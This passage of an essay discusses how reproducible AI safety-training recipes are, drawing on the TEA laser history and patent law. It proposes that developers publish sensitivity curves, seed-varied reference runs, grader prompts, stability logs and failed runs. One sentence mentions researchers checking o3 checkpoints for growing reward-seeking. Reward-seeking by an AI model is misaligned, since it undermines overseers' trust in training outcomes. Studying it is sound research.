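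The court replied that readers have to know which substitutes will work. Khursheed and colleagues also had skilled people and published methods, but their version didn't improve behavior in agent scenarios. Lowet has ties to Anthropic, so the more successful rebuild may not have relied on the published material alone.

Maiya and colleagues argue for full openness because character training is a critical part of how companies build assistants, yet academics have barely studied it. An open pipeline lets an outsider change one part and keep the rest, which is how researchers isolated the training-inference mismatch in verl. Partial disclosure is also useful, since STAR-1 used the data-generation step from deliberative alignment without OpenAI's model, policies or code. Even open releases leave things out. Maiya and colleagues adjusted the wording of their constitutions after testing early models,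 and the finished text doesn't show which wordings failed.

Even a bare description can be useful. Collins found that publications mainly told scientists what had been done and by whom. The inventors of the TEA laser had gone ahead despite assurances that it couldn't work, but after the announcement, other scientists knew that it could. More recently, the agents in *TrainExplorer* did better when they could read about methods they might not have tried otherwise. But descriptions can mislead, and some of the laser scientists said the early articles would have done more harm than good. Papers also mostly report successes, so they are more useful for finding approaches to try than for ruling approaches out.

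A description of a recipe may be enough for a reader to start experimenting and eventually produce an effect in the right direction. To match the size of the developer's result, or to know when the recipe will fail, the reader needs access to its components and a record of what happened when someone changed them.

### Cheap additions that would help

Developers could make their recipes much more usable without releasing their largest models. The most useful addition may be a sensitivity curve, which shows how the results change as one setting moves away from its chosen value. With one, the laser laboratory would have known that its electrodes didn't need precise machining. A developer could train a small open model with three learning rates and three strengths of KL penalty, then report harmful answers and over-refusal for all nine combinations. If each run took 6 GPU-hours, like STAR-1's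 SFT run, all nine would take 54 GPU-hours and cost about $108 at $2 per GPU-hour. The best values might differ on a larger model, but readers would know which settings to search first.

A small reference run on the same open model would give outsiders a baseline for their own version. It should include several random seeds, because results can vary so much between seeds that a correct copy could easily look wrong when compared with a single published score.

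Grader prompts take almost no effort to publish. A few hundred labeled answers would also help, because an outsider who has to rely on a different grader could use them to check how often it agrees with the original.

Stability logs from the original run would help outsiders diagnose a failed run of their own. The most useful logs would record the reward, answer length, and the gap between the generator's and the trainer's probabilities at each step. They would also include over-refusal measured at every saved checkpoint. A group whose reward collapsed could then check whether the original run had shown the same early signs.

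Developers have less reason to publish failed attempts, even though these could save other groups the most work. Experiments and failed runs took most of the H100 time on Olmo 3, and much of what Ai2 learned from them would take a lot of compute to rediscover. Patent law gives inventors a reason to keep quiet about failures. In *Enzo v. Calgene*, a court counted an inventor's own failed experiments as evidence that the patent claimed too much. Similarly, listing the models on which a safety recipe failed makes the recipe look less general, but that list is an outsider's best available guide to when the recipe will fail again.

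### Access without disclosure

Developers can also let people use a system without explaining how it works. Hosted training services offer RL software this way, and OpenAI shared o3 checkpoints with Apollo for research. With this kind of access, researchers can answer questions that they couldn't answer from any paper, such as whether reward-seeking grew during a private training run.

A company that rents out a training system keeps control of it and can change it, raise the price or withdraw it. Because an owner keeps this kind of control, the Federal Circuit refused to treat a program for sale as a disclosed one. Customers who rent the training system may get a safe model without learning enough to make another one elsewhere.

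Working inside a developer's laboratory comes closer to how the laser scientists learned. A visitor can see which warnings the staff take seriously, which settings they check first and what they do when a run starts to fail. The laser study suggests that a short tour wouldn't be enough. Hosts sometimes showed visitors only part of the equipment, and visitors couldn't ask about details they didn't know were important. Even people who had seen everything couldn't teach others unless they had built a laser themselves. An outside researcher would therefore learn most by running the safety training, including some runs that fail. Other groups would benefit only if the developer let the researcher publish what happened.
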